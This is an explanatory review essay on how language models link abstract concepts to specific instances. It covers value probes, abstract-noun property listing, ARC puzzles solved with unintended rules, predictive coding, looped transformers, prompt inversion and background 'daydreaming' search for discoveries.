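A definition can be recited, but the model's internal activity gives another way to look for a concept. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, studied ten values, including equality, curiosity and courage, in six open models with 3 billion to 9 billion weights. For each value they collected texts that discussed it in general terms, along with unrelated texts, and had GPT-4o score every word from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. They then trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the activity x at one layer:

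score = max(0, w · x + b).

Each probe uses a direction w to represent a value. The researchers trained the probes only on general discussions, but also applied them to concrete events and to the reasoning behind particular decisions. For example, a curiosity probe should respond to a story about children who spend hours deciphering a diary from the attic, even though the story never mentions curiosity. In all six models, the probes scored material about their own value higher than material about the others.

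To check that the models use this information, Zhang and colleagues also added w to the model's activity while it read about an event or a choice. Strengthening the direction for equality made the model more likely to judge that an event concerned equality and to choose the option that favoured equality. Weakening it had the opposite effect. A direction learned from abstract descriptions therefore influenced concrete decisions, as expected if the models have a downward path.

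The same intervention didn't change the model's judgements of abstract texts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors, but a simpler explanation is how they selected the texts. They had removed events the model was already nearly certain about, while most of the abstract texts were clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant. If the intervention multiplied the odds of "relevant" by 2.7, a probability of 50 per cent would rise to 73 per cent, but one of 99 per cent would rise only to 99.6.

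GPT-4o generated both the scores and much of the material, so shared vocabulary may explain part of the transfer. A discussion of curiosity and a story about it may both use words like "discover". The intervention also supplies the value from outside, much as researchers supplied "green" to Claude's poems, so it doesn't show how often a model would apply the value by itself.

### Knowledge that a model doesn't use unprompted

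In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested what models list when they aren't told which aspect of a concept to consider. They gave 21 models a task from an earlier experiment, in which people had listed properties or situations that came to mind for abstract nouns. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert or creativity. Each model listed four properties for each of 293 nouns, and another model sorted the properties into sensory and motor experience, emotions and other internal states, social content, and associations between words.

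For each noun, the researchers calculated the share of a model's properties in each category, then correlated these shares with those in people's answers across nouns. This measures whether models mention emotion for the same nouns as people do, not just as often overall. If people linked "justice" but not "theory" with emotion, and a model did the reverse, the totals would match but the correlation would be negative.

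No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Models relied more on word associations than people did and mentioned emotions and internal states less often. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. A second experiment with different words and categories gave a similar result: the best model scored 0.33, compared with 0.91 between people.

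The researchers then asked the models directly how strongly they related 751 nouns to each of 14 dimensions, such as emotion, colour and morality. This time the best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people, and larger models generally did better. Two small Gemma models also contained features that tracked many of these dimensions. Strengthening such a feature in the smaller model made it list more properties related to that dimension.

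So the models have much of the relevant knowledge but use it differently when they have to choose particulars themselves. A rating question names the dimension, and the model only has to rate how well a word fits it. When listing properties, the model has to choose the dimension too. This resembles Marblestone's point that what a network can do with its knowledge depends on the question, although here no answer is strictly wrong. "Creativity" is a good association for "art", so a model that lists it instead of "awe" has still found an instance, even though most people would answer differently.

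### A right answer from the wrong rule

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, consists of puzzles with right answers. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation. The solver has to reason in both directions, inferring the rule from these examples and then applying it to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as numbers, with an arbitrary code for each colour.

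Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models for the rule as well as the grid. One puzzle showed a row of colours, and the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right colour but described a different rule: find the codes that appear least often, put them in numerical order and take the second smallest. A small invented puzzle shows how both rules can fit:

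| | Row of colour codes | Middle colour | Second-smallest of the rarest codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 1 4 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Example | 2 8 5 8 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Test | 6 3 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Further test | 3 1 6 | 1 | 3 |

In the second example, 8 appears twice, so the rarest codes are 2, 5 and 9. The code 5 is both the second smallest and the middle of the row. Someone who checked only the first test would conclude that a model using the numerical rule had understood the puzzle. The rule fails on the further test, which contains the same colours in a different order. It could also fail if the colours were given different code numbers, even though the picture would look the same.

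Beger and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, used ConceptARC for this study. Mitchell and others created this set of 480 simple puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", in 2023. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported that people solved 91 per cent of the puzzles and GPT-4 only 25 per cent. Beger and colleagues counted only first attempts and found that people solved 73 per cent and OpenAI's o3 solved up to 77 per cent when it received the grids as numbers.

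In the setting where the researchers examined the rules, about 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. The share was the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro as for o3, and about 19 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. The human figure is uncertain because about 19 per cent of people's rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. People saw the puzzles as pictures, and might also have found numerical shortcuts if they had seen numbers, as the models did. A model's stated rule may not be how it solved the puzzle, though the rule matched the grid in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked.

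When models received pictures, they described the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. With access to programming tools, o3 described the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2 per cent. For Gemini the figures were 23.5 and 5.8 per cent. The models often misjudged the size of the grid in the picture, so part of the difficulty was in seeing the grid rather than in applying a known rule.

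### Newer models and more uses of a rule

Scores on the original ARC puzzles rose quickly. The best program in the 2024 ARC Prize competition solved about 54 per cent of a private set, according to Beger and colleagues. A pre-release version of o3 then solved 76 per cent of a different set at low reasoning effort and 88 per cent at high effort. These scores measure only whether the output grids are correct, so they don't show which rules the systems inferred.

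Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, adapted the potemkin tests to ask newer models about those rules. They kept to the original puzzles, although the best scores on them were already close to the maximum and the ARC Prize Foundation had released an interactive successor, ARC-AGI-3. Their test isn't a rerun of the potemkin study, because it replaces haikus and biases with the rules of 400 ARC puzzles. For each puzzle, a model had to do five things:

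- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- create a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work out a possible starting grid from a finished one

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87.6 per cent of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five tasks on 37.6 per cent. Kimi K2.5, an open model, solved far fewer of the ordinary puzzles (63.4 per cent) but passed all five tasks about as often (38.6 per cent). The best of the five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed all five on about 58 per cent.

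Some of this drop is expected, because a model with an independent 85 per cent chance of passing each task would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. To account for this, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials when given five different tasks, compared with 20.2 per cent when given the same task five times. Using a rule in different ways therefore adds some difficulty, but repetition alone would have produced most of the failures.

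Working backwards from the finished grid was the easiest of the five tasks, and writing the program was among the hardest. This counts against the idea that models learn rules easily but have trouble running them in reverse. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because a program had to work on many grids, while the backward task needed only one starting grid that produced the right result.

The models passed all five tasks only 1 to 8 per cent of the time on 50 new puzzles, which they couldn't have seen in training. They also accepted 47 to 71 per cent of the wrong answers people had made for these puzzles. Such answers often follow a rule close to the right one, so accepting them suggests that the model had only a rough version of the rule. Most models ran with limited reasoning effort, and more effort might have raised their scores.

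### Telling the two kinds of failure apart

A wrong answer counts against a model's ability to apply a rule only if the model had the right rule when it answered. The best candidates for such failures in *PotARCin* are cases where a model wrote a correct program but got another task on the same puzzle wrong. Beger and colleagues found that the program was consistent with the model's other answers 99.1 per cent of the time when those answers were right, and 21.1 per cent when they were wrong. They see this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have correctly stated.

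The way the figure is measured partly explains why it is low, because a correct program will usually contradict a wrong answer. Each task also began in a new context containing the original examples but not the model's program, so the model had to infer the rule again and may have inferred a different one. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were common to both runs. Some apparent failures to apply a rule may therefore be failures to infer it again.

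Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested each inferred rule more thoroughly. They generated 1,600 new puzzles about the same 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best open model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 per cent of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

If the model either applied the right rule perfectly or found nothing useful, it would get all ten grids right in about 63 per cent of the puzzles. If it had an independent 63.5 per cent chance on each grid, it would do so in only about 1 per cent. The actual share lies between these, so the model must often have solved some grids in a puzzle and missed others. Either a shortcut, like the numerical rule for the row of colours, or mistakes in applying the right rule would produce this pattern.

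The models' internal activity gives some support to the first explanation. Puzzles clustered in it mainly by the operation they required, such as recolouring or moving an object, and less by concepts such as "inside and outside". The models had formed general categories, but often not the ones the puzzles were meant to test. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 83 per cent of grids about centres but only 33 per cent of those about counting.

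A model that uses an unintended rule has therefore failed at abstraction, even when it produces the right grid. The stronger evidence of failure to apply a concept comes from GPT-4o, which could tell that its verse didn't rhyme, and from o3, which could describe a rule but not draw the result, though these tasks also involve other skills, such as judging sounds from text and reading a picture. The grounding gap doesn't fit well as a failure of either abstraction or application, since the models had the knowledge and used it when a question pointed to it. None of these tests requires a model to find one particular fact, as inverse search does.

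For the grid puzzles, a cleaner test would put the correct rule in the prompt and ask the model to apply it to all ten grids. Any remaining mistakes could not come from inferring the wrong rule.

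## Whether feedback and repeated computation supply what is missing

Most of the models described so far pass information only upwards through their layers. Researchers have built networks that also pass it back down, some of them long before the transformer. If today's models fall short because they lack this feedback, these networks should do better.

### One set of weights for each direction

Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced the Helmholtz machine in 1995. They named it after Hermann von Helmholtz, a nineteenth-century physicist who described perception as unconscious inference about the causes of sensations. The network has recognition weights, which lead up from the data to hidden causes, and generative weights, which lead down from the causes to the data.

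The wake-sleep algorithm uses a network's recognition weights to train its generative weights, and vice versa. Take the 100 remembered scenes from the first section, and suppose the network is given only the animal and has to infer the place. In the wake phase, the input is a real bird, and the recognition weights select a place, such as the garden. Training then adjusts the generative weights to make a bird in a garden more probable. In the sleep phase, there is no input, and the generative weights generate a scene by picking a place and then an animal. Training then adjusts the recognition weights to infer that place from the animal. If the generative weights match the table, 80 per cent of the generated birds come from gardens, so the recognition weights are trained to assign p(garden given bird) a value of 0.80.

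The sleep phase trains a network on the output of a forward model, as Byrnes had in mind for reverse questions. Because this is amortised inference, the recognition weights learn only to infer causes from the data.

Hinton and colleagues trained such networks on small images of handwritten digits, and the networks could then produce convincing new digits from the top down. But early in training the generated data look nothing like real data, so the recognition weights are trained on the wrong examples. The usual version also infers each hidden cause separately, although evidence for one cause often makes another less likely. If the grass is wet, for instance, learning that it rained makes it less likely that a sprinkler was on. Variational autoencoders, introduced in 2013, keep the two directions but train them together by backpropagation, the standard method of sending error signals back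 through the layers to adjust the weights.

### Predictions down, errors up

Rao and Ballard's predictive coding, described earlier as a theory of the brain, is also a way to build and train artificial networks. Each level keeps an estimate r of the hidden causes and uses a table of weights, U, to predict the activity x of the level below. It also receives a prediction of its own activity from the level above. In the simplest version, each step changes the estimate by

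change in r = k × [Uᵀ(x − U r) / σ² + (r_above − r) / σ_above²],

where k is the step size and the two σ² terms are the variances of the signal from below and the prediction from above. The first term reduces the error in what the level predicted. The second pulls the estimate towards what the level above expects.

In the earlier example, the level above predicted a brightness of 10 with a variance of 4, and the eye's signal was 16 with a variance of 1. If U is 1, k is 0.4 and the estimate starts at 10, the first step adds 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and the second adds 0.4 × (3.6 − 0.6) = 1.2. The estimate goes from 10 to 12.4, 13.6 and 14.2, and settles at 14.8, the value the direct formula gave.

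The weights change more slowly, in proportion to (x − U r)rᵀ. Updating a connection requires only the error and the activity at its two ends. Rao and colleagues consider this more plausible in a brain than backpropagation.

To train a classifier with predictive coding, researchers fix the image at one end of the network and the correct label at the other, let the activity in the layers between them settle, and then adjust the weights. According to *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), such networks have matched those trained with backpropagation on simple tasks, including generating data and recalling associated memories.

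Deeper networks have been harder to train. Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026), in *Error Highways*, explain that the error at the output shrinks exponentially as it passes through the layers, so the middle of the network hardly learns. If each layer passed on half the error, a layer ten steps away would receive about a thousandth of it. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the original method lost significant accuracy as image classifiers got deeper, while a modified version remained about as accurate as backpropagation.

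Mohammadi and Ororbia's remedy is to connect the output error directly to selected layers. *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025) instead changes how the network scales its signals with depth. Both methods can train networks of up to 128 layers, but only on simple tasks, such as classifying small pictures of digits or clothes. According to the 2025 thesis, large photograph collections remain a challenge, "let alone large language models". Settling also takes many steps for each example, whereas backpropagation needs one pass up and one pass down.

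Making predictive coding scale better might not add a downward path, because where its weight changes match those of backpropagation, it produces the same network. In *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) prove that a stable form of predictive coding makes nearly the same weight changes as backpropagation in linear networks much wider than they are deep. They also found close agreement in experiments with wide nonlinear networks, including transformers.

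Direction also matters, because feedback affects the answer only if the predictions run from causes down to data, as they do in Rao and Ballard's model. If a classifier predicts from image to label, the label is fixed only during training, so afterward every layer can match its prediction exactly. The network then settles on the same values as an ordinary forward pass.

### Sending a late result back to an early layer

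In a standard transformer, a conclusion from layer 20 can get back to layer 5 only as a written token, which carries about 17 bits. In Qwen3-32B, the vector used to choose that token takes up about 82,000 bits at 16 bits per number, though much of that may be redundant.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested feeding an internal vector back into the model, which can carry more information than a single word. They used two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. They selected questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each step alone. They recorded the vector at one layer, ran the same prompt again, and put that vector into an earlier layer at the same position. The earlier layers could then use what the later ones had computed.

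The table shows the percentage of failed questions that at least one such transfer repaired, with the vector taken either at the end of the first step's wording (here, "Imagine") or at the end of the prompt:

| Model | End of first step | End of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57.3 | 57.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66.3 | 56.4 |
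| Pythia 12B | 63.2 | 61.8 |

These figures are generous because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. Nobody knows in advance which pair to use, and Biran and colleagues say the method isn't practical for answering questions. They expect letting the model write out its steps to work far better.

Biran and colleagues think the models failed because they identified the linking person or thing, such as John Lennon, too late, in layers above those that store facts about it. In LLaMA 3 8B, the link first became readable at layer 11.9 on average when the model answered wrongly and at 8.9 when it answered correctly. But in two of the six models, it appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers. Lateness also can't explain why Balesni and colleagues' models failed on invented facts even when training had put the two facts in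 the right order of layers. Biran and colleagues' method, back-patching, corrected answers to questions about facts that the models already knew well enough to use.

### Running the same layers again

A looped model builds this return path into its design and trains the model to use it. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion weights and only eight distinct layers. Two layers convert the text into vectors e, four form a core R that runs repeatedly, and two more, C, convert the result into next-token probabilities p:

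sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for each pass i, then p = C(s_r) after r passes.

The starting state s₀ is random. The vectors e enter on every pass, so the text affects every step of the repeated calculation. With 32 passes, the text goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. During training, the number of passes varied randomly, averaging about 32.

The output of the core's top layer becomes part of the input to its bottom layer, so higher layers do affect lower ones. But the same computation can be unrolled into a 132-layer feedforward network in which many layers share weights. Looping therefore addresses Byrnes's objection about the limited number of steps, but it adds no kind of step that a deeper transformer lacks.

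For comparison, the researchers trained a second model of the same size on the same data, but ran its core only once. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved 9.0 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems and the comparison model solved 1.8 per cent. After 800 billion tokens, the looped model solved 34.8 per cent with 32 passes and none with a single pass. The looped model also used more computation, equivalent to 132 layers compared with eight for the comparison model.

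Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, used far more data, 7.7 trillion tokens, to train two models called Ouro. The smaller model has 1.4 billion weights in 24 layers and runs the whole stack four times. It scored 82.4 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 59.6 for Qwen3-4B, a model almost three times its size. On MMLU, a broad exam that depends more on factual knowledge, it scored 67.4 to Qwen3-4B's 73.2. Ouro and Qwen3-4B had different training data, so the loop may not have caused either difference.

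Ouro can also stop early. After each pass, a small extra network gives the probability of stopping there. If the first three probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the chance of having stopped by the third pass is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.84. With a threshold of 0.8, the model would answer after three passes instead of four.

### More use from the same knowledge

To find out what looping improves, Zhu and colleagues trained small models, with and without loops, on invented biographies and measured how much of the information each could reproduce. Both kinds stored about two bits per weight, so repeating layers doesn't let a model store more facts with the same number of weights.

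A second test required little knowledge but many steps. The models had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, without writing anything down. For example, 5 × 7 + 4 is 39, so the answer is 16. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on expressions of three lengths:

| Layers × passes | Length 10 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
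| 2 × 1 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 × 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 × 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 × 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 × 1 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 × 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 × 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

Every looped model here does as much computation as the 12-layer model in the last row. The looped models with two and three layers still beat it at every length with a fraction of its weights, so extra computation can't be the whole explanation. Shared weights may help because the task repeats the same operation, which a looped model has to learn only once. *CHASE* (2026) reports a similar advantage for looped versions of Mamba, a language model design that doesn't use attention.

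Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn three-step questions about invented people. This is relevant to the two-hop failures described earlier, though these models had practice questions. One experiment used 120,000 of them, 15 per cent of all possible questions.

Geiping and colleagues' results fit this pattern less well. They write that looping helped most on hard tasks and less on recalling scientific facts, and the school mathematics scores support this. But after training on 180 billion tokens, the looped model was 7.4 points ahead of its twin on a test of science recall and only 2.2 points ahead on a set of harder science questions. On another science test, giving the finished model a relevant fact before each question raised its score from 38.2 to 49.2 per cent. The researchers conclude that the model reasons well but has memorised few facts. However, some ordinary models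 gained just as much from the hint, and many of the comparison models had been trained on more text.

*Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) sums up related work as a trade-off in which looping helps a model use knowledge, but storing more knowledge takes more weights. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each pass through the loop also adds to the time needed for a token, and that a standard implementation stores separate attention keys and values for every pass. When Ouro was generating text, its developers kept only the last pass's keys and values, which avoided most of the extra storage and barely changed the model's score on school mathematics.

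Ouro's loop lets it revise its answers. When it judged whether two questions meant the same thing, its answers after the second and fourth passes matched only 36 per cent of the time. But the loop doesn't seem to provide the open-ended search that Byrnes described, because the model doesn't benefit from more passes than it used in training. The developers began with eight passes, found training unstable and cut the number to four. When they ran the larger reasoning model for eight passes, its score on olympiad problems fell from 76.4 to 39.3 per cent.

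Zhu and colleagues prove that a simplified looped transformer can determine whether one item in a network of facts leads to another, using a number of passes that grows only with the logarithm of the distance between them. Each pass joins known paths end to end, so the reach can double from 1 link to 2, 4 and 8. Brinkmann's tree-climbing model moved back only one link per layer. But Zhu's proof applies to a model without a causal mask, whose vectors must be twice as long as the number of items. A network of a million people would require vectors of two million numbers each.

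None of these experiments tests whether a model can recall a fact in reverse. There is little reason to expect a loop to help with this, because a looped model still learns by predicting the next token.

### Choosing a sentence before its words

Another design moves from the abstract to the concrete at the output. Meta's Large Concept Model, published in December 2024, works on whole sentences. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector, the model predicts the vector of the next sentence, and a decoder turns that vector into words.

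The first version learned to predict one vector with the smallest average error, and it wrote poorly. Many different sentences can follow a given text, and the average of their vectors need not correspond to any good sentence. Later versions used diffusion to settle on one possibility and wrote much better, but a token-level model of the same size, trained on the same data, still scored slightly higher at continuing stories. A larger version with seven billion weights was competitive with token-level models of similar size at summarising. It also worked in many languages, although it was trained in English, because the encoder and decoder already covered them.

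The model thus fixes the content of a sentence before it generates any of the words. The rhyming experiments showed that a token-level model may or may not do this. The sentence vector already holds nearly all of the sentence's content, so the decoder has little detail to add. The harder step, from a general idea to one particular sentence, happens when the model predicts the vector.

### What an outside program can recover

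*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers almost never discard the particulars of the text they are reading, so a failure to recover those particulars would rarely be due to their loss. If the weights start at random values, then with probability one, any two different prompts give different vectors at the last token, both before and after training.

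The proof relies on the vector changing smoothly with the weights. For any two given prompts, the weight settings that make their vectors identical are either all possible settings or a set with zero volume. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing settings that give the prompts different vectors. A random start followed by ordinary training has no chance of landing in the remaining set. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in six models and found no identical vectors.

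Their program, SIPIT, uses this to recover a prompt from the vectors at one layer. It tries tokens at the first position, running the model each time, until the result matches the recorded vector. It then keeps that token and moves to the next position. This works because the mask makes each vector depend only on the tokens up to that point. To avoid trying the whole vocabulary, the program calculates which tokens would bring the vector closer to the target. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour.

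SIPIT needs the vectors at every position. The last position's vector is enough in principle to identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of doing this to future work. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, repeated the test of SIPIT on 100 short prompts and also recovered every one. At its most thorough setting, their own slower method recovered 97.5 per cent of prompts exactly, and its errors were mostly on common function words. Like SIPIT, it needs a copy of the model's weights and a separate search for every token.

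These searches resemble analysis by synthesis. The model computes the forward step, but the outside program proposes the tokens and checks the results, and nothing inside an ordinary forward pass does either. The model can use a detail only if its later layers have learned to read it. Two prompts can have different vectors even if the difference is too small to affect any answer. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair found was only 0.001 apart.

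This kind of preservation requires no training. The theorem holds even for a network with random weights, which keeps every detail of its prompt but can't answer questions about it. The theorem also covers only knowledge in the prompt. SIPIT can recover the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" when it is in a model's prompt, but not from the weights of a model trained on it.

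## What the gap costs in capability

A model that can't recall a fact in reverse will fail some quiz questions, but several critics suspect that the damage goes much further. Together, their points form an argument that starts with training data. If a model can recall a fact only in the form in which it learned it, the training text has to state the fact in every form that someone might need. The invented biographies described earlier each contain a name and six details. Giving any one of these seven items and asking for any other makes 42 possible questions, and a biography written in a fixed order gives practice only at the 21 in which the given item comes before the requested one.

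According to this argument, a model that can't get from a general idea to all the instances it knows won't notice that two of them are related. Many new ideas are connections of this kind, so the model should also be poor at inventing.

Dwarkesh Patel has for years asked AI researchers why models haven't made discoveries by connecting what they know. The Marginal Revolution post *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes him asking Dario Amodei. Patel said models had memorised almost everything people have written, yet had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. Even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much, he said, would notice that two things cause the same symptom and that this suggests a cure. The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog, joked in 2023 that models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked for them, though by February 2025 he was less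 sure.

Patel's example requires the kind of recall that fails in the reversal experiments. Both statements end with the symptom, so a model that starts from one cause has to go from the symptom back to the other cause. This may not matter for common illnesses, because medical books also list causes under symptoms.

People sometimes get from an abstract pattern to a specific memory in a seemingly unrelated field. In *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, the creator of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos gives an example. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery had found a formula for the spacing between zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. The physicist Freeman Dyson recognised the formula from the study of energy levels in atomic nuclei.

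The data part of the argument is the weakest, because a missing route is only one of several possible reasons why models need so much text. Marblestone's hunch, as he told Patel, is that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, which switch on at different stages of development, while AI developers use a few mathematically simple ones. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, allows that children's ability to choose what they learn about could in theory fully explain why they need less data than models. But Gwern doubts it, because the things children choose to look at don't seem especially informative.

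### Searching for connections in the background

In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern answers Patel's question by citing two differences between models and human researchers. First, a deployed model's weights are frozen, so it can't learn from its own work. Gwern knows of no one with severe amnesia for new events who has produced a major new idea. Second, people never stop thinking, whereas a model computes only in response to a prompt. A pun or the answer to an old problem may come to someone who is busy with something else.

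Gwern proposes a "day-dreaming loop" to fill this gap:

- A program picks two stored facts or concepts at random.
- A language model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
- Another model rates the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
- The program adds the good results to the store, where they can take part in later pairs.

The last step lets the loop reach combinations of three or more ideas without testing them all directly. If A and B produce something interesting, the program can later pair the result with C. The loop also benefits because recognising a good idea is often easier than producing one, as with a pun.

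This explanation differs from Marblestone's. Gwern thinks that models can come close to real insight when a prompt gives them the right hints, which suggests that they can work with a connection between two things once both are in the context. The loop puts them there by chance, so no model has to start from an idea and recall a distant memory.

A background search through pairs of facts would take a lot of computation. A store of one million facts contains about 500 billion pairs. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens about each pair, it would write 500 trillion tokens, about 14 times as many as Qwen3-32B was trained on. Searching only the likely pairs would avoid most of that computation, but Gwern points out that the unlikely pairs may be the valuable ones. He guesses that background search could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use, and few customers would pay that much for an occasional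 insight. He therefore expects AI companies to use it mainly to create training data for cheaper models.

Two studies from 2026 tested related ideas, with mixed results. In *Discovery by Dreaming*, Zahn, Evans and Eagleman (2026) built a system that places stored knowledge from two scientific fields side by side and has a language model look for links. Judges accepted the links for all five genuine pairs of fields and for at most one of five shuffled pairs. The result is encouraging, but five pairs is a very small sample.

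Their other system fine-tuned models on material that a model had generated from earlier conversations, including paraphrases and alternative answers. Under matched conditions, the average effect was 1.2 percentage points or less for each of three models. A setting with more trainable weights gave a gain of 5.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B, but longer training produced no such gain in models with 70 billion weights or more. The test was also poorly suited to detecting discoveries, since in one of its items the user only says "hi". Zahn and colleagues conclude that both systems support their theory, but the matched comparison doesn't support a conclusion that strong.

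Ono Filho (2026), in *Interrupting the Loop*, let models continue their own text for 4,500 tokens at a time with no task. He began with an elaborate design that included a judge inside the loop, much like Gwern's critic, and removed its parts one by one. Most of the benefit came from discouraging repetition and from inserting a sentence every few hundred tokens to change the subject, while the judge added nothing. The interruptions raised another model's ratings of surprise by 1.2 to 1.4 points and of connection by 0.7 to 0.9, on scales from 0 to 10.

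Even these gains may be overstated. When the inserted sentences repeated in a fixed cycle, the models often copied what they had written after an earlier appearance of the same sentence. The rating model was given only the most recent text, so it rated the copying as a surprising connection. None of the texts developed into a coherent whole. Ono Filho also tried the interruptions on an automatically checked programming problem, packing items into bins as they arrive. The models produced three to four times as many valid, distinct methods with the interruptions as without them, but the best method was no better. His loop never paired stored facts, so it tests Gwern's proposal only loosely, but the results do suggest that variety is easier to get than quality.

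### Choosing the link before writing

Real discoveries are poor test cases because nobody can be sure what a model's training data contained. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses artificial tasks in which the researchers controlled all the relevant facts. Riddles such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." inspired the tasks. The writer of such a riddle has to think of the answer first, even though it comes last, because it determines which two words, here "shoes" and "spies", will go together.

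In the simplest task, five "parents" (categories) have 500 "children" (members) each. Each training example gives two children of the same parent, then the parent. The model has to produce new examples of the same kind. It never gets a list of which children belong to which parent, so it has to recall this from its weights.

The score is the share of outputs that are correct, absent from the training data and different from one another. If a model writes eight examples, of which three are wrong, two appear in the training data and one repeats another, the score is 2/8.

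The efficient method is to choose a parent and then pick any two of its children. This requires learning only which children belong to which parent, a total of 5 × 500 = 2,500 links. Next-token training steers the model away from this method because the parent comes after both children in the sequence. The model can predict the parent by looking up the one they share, so it isn't trained to choose a parent in advance. To predict the second child, it has to learn which children can follow the first. There are 5 × 500 × 500 = 1.25 million such combinations, but the training set had only 50,000 examples.

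Nagarajan and colleagues compared this with multi-token training, in which a model learns to predict all the tokens at once, without seeing the earlier ones. They mixed it with ordinary next-token training. This made the score of Gemma, a model with two billion weights, nearly five times as high on this task and on another that required finding triangles in a network. Models with about 90 million weights scored up to five times as high with diffusion training as with next-token training, while multi-token training helped them little or not at all. The researchers think multi-token training is too hard for small models to learn from.

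Next-token models failed mostly by copying their training data. Multi-token training reduced the copying in nearly every comparison, but the model could still memorise. When given a prompt from its training data, it reproduced the matching example perfectly.

They also put the parent first, so that a next-token model could choose it before the children. As expected, this helped, but the next-token model still did much worse than the multi-token model did with the original order, so choosing the parent too late can't be the whole problem. In the triangle task, no order helps, because each of the three points has to be connected to both of the others.

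Putting ten random letters before each training example, and new random letters before each request, also had a large effect that nobody fully understands. With the letters, the models gave varied answers even when they always chose the most probable token. Without them, Gemma scored close to zero even when it sampled its tokens at random. (The comparisons above used the letters for both kinds of training.) One guess is that the letters let the model settle on a single idea before it writes, instead of choosing among many ideas word by word.

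This is some of the best evidence that next-token training makes it harder to get from a general idea to new instances of it. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the problem as inefficient use of data, and they expect the difference to shrink as the training set grows. They don't claim that next-token models can never learn the tasks. Their only test of realistic writing was summarizing news articles. Larger multi-token models wrote slightly more varied summaries of the same quality on one set of articles, but the improvement was inconsistent on another. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, names multi-token and diffusion training as possible remedies for the "safe" ideas that language models tend to produce. It cites Nagarajan and colleagues for multi-token training, so it adds no independent support for that remedy.

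### Written reasoning, search and many attempts

Current systems rarely have to answer in a single pass. Writing out the reasoning let GPT-4o combine facts it couldn't otherwise combine, and it let GPT-4 find the Bible verse that comes before a given one. These problems had an obvious intermediate step to write down, which is missing when the task is to find an unexpected connection. Nagarajan and colleagues doubt that writing out thoughts is an efficient way to search a large space, because the model may have to list the candidates one by one.

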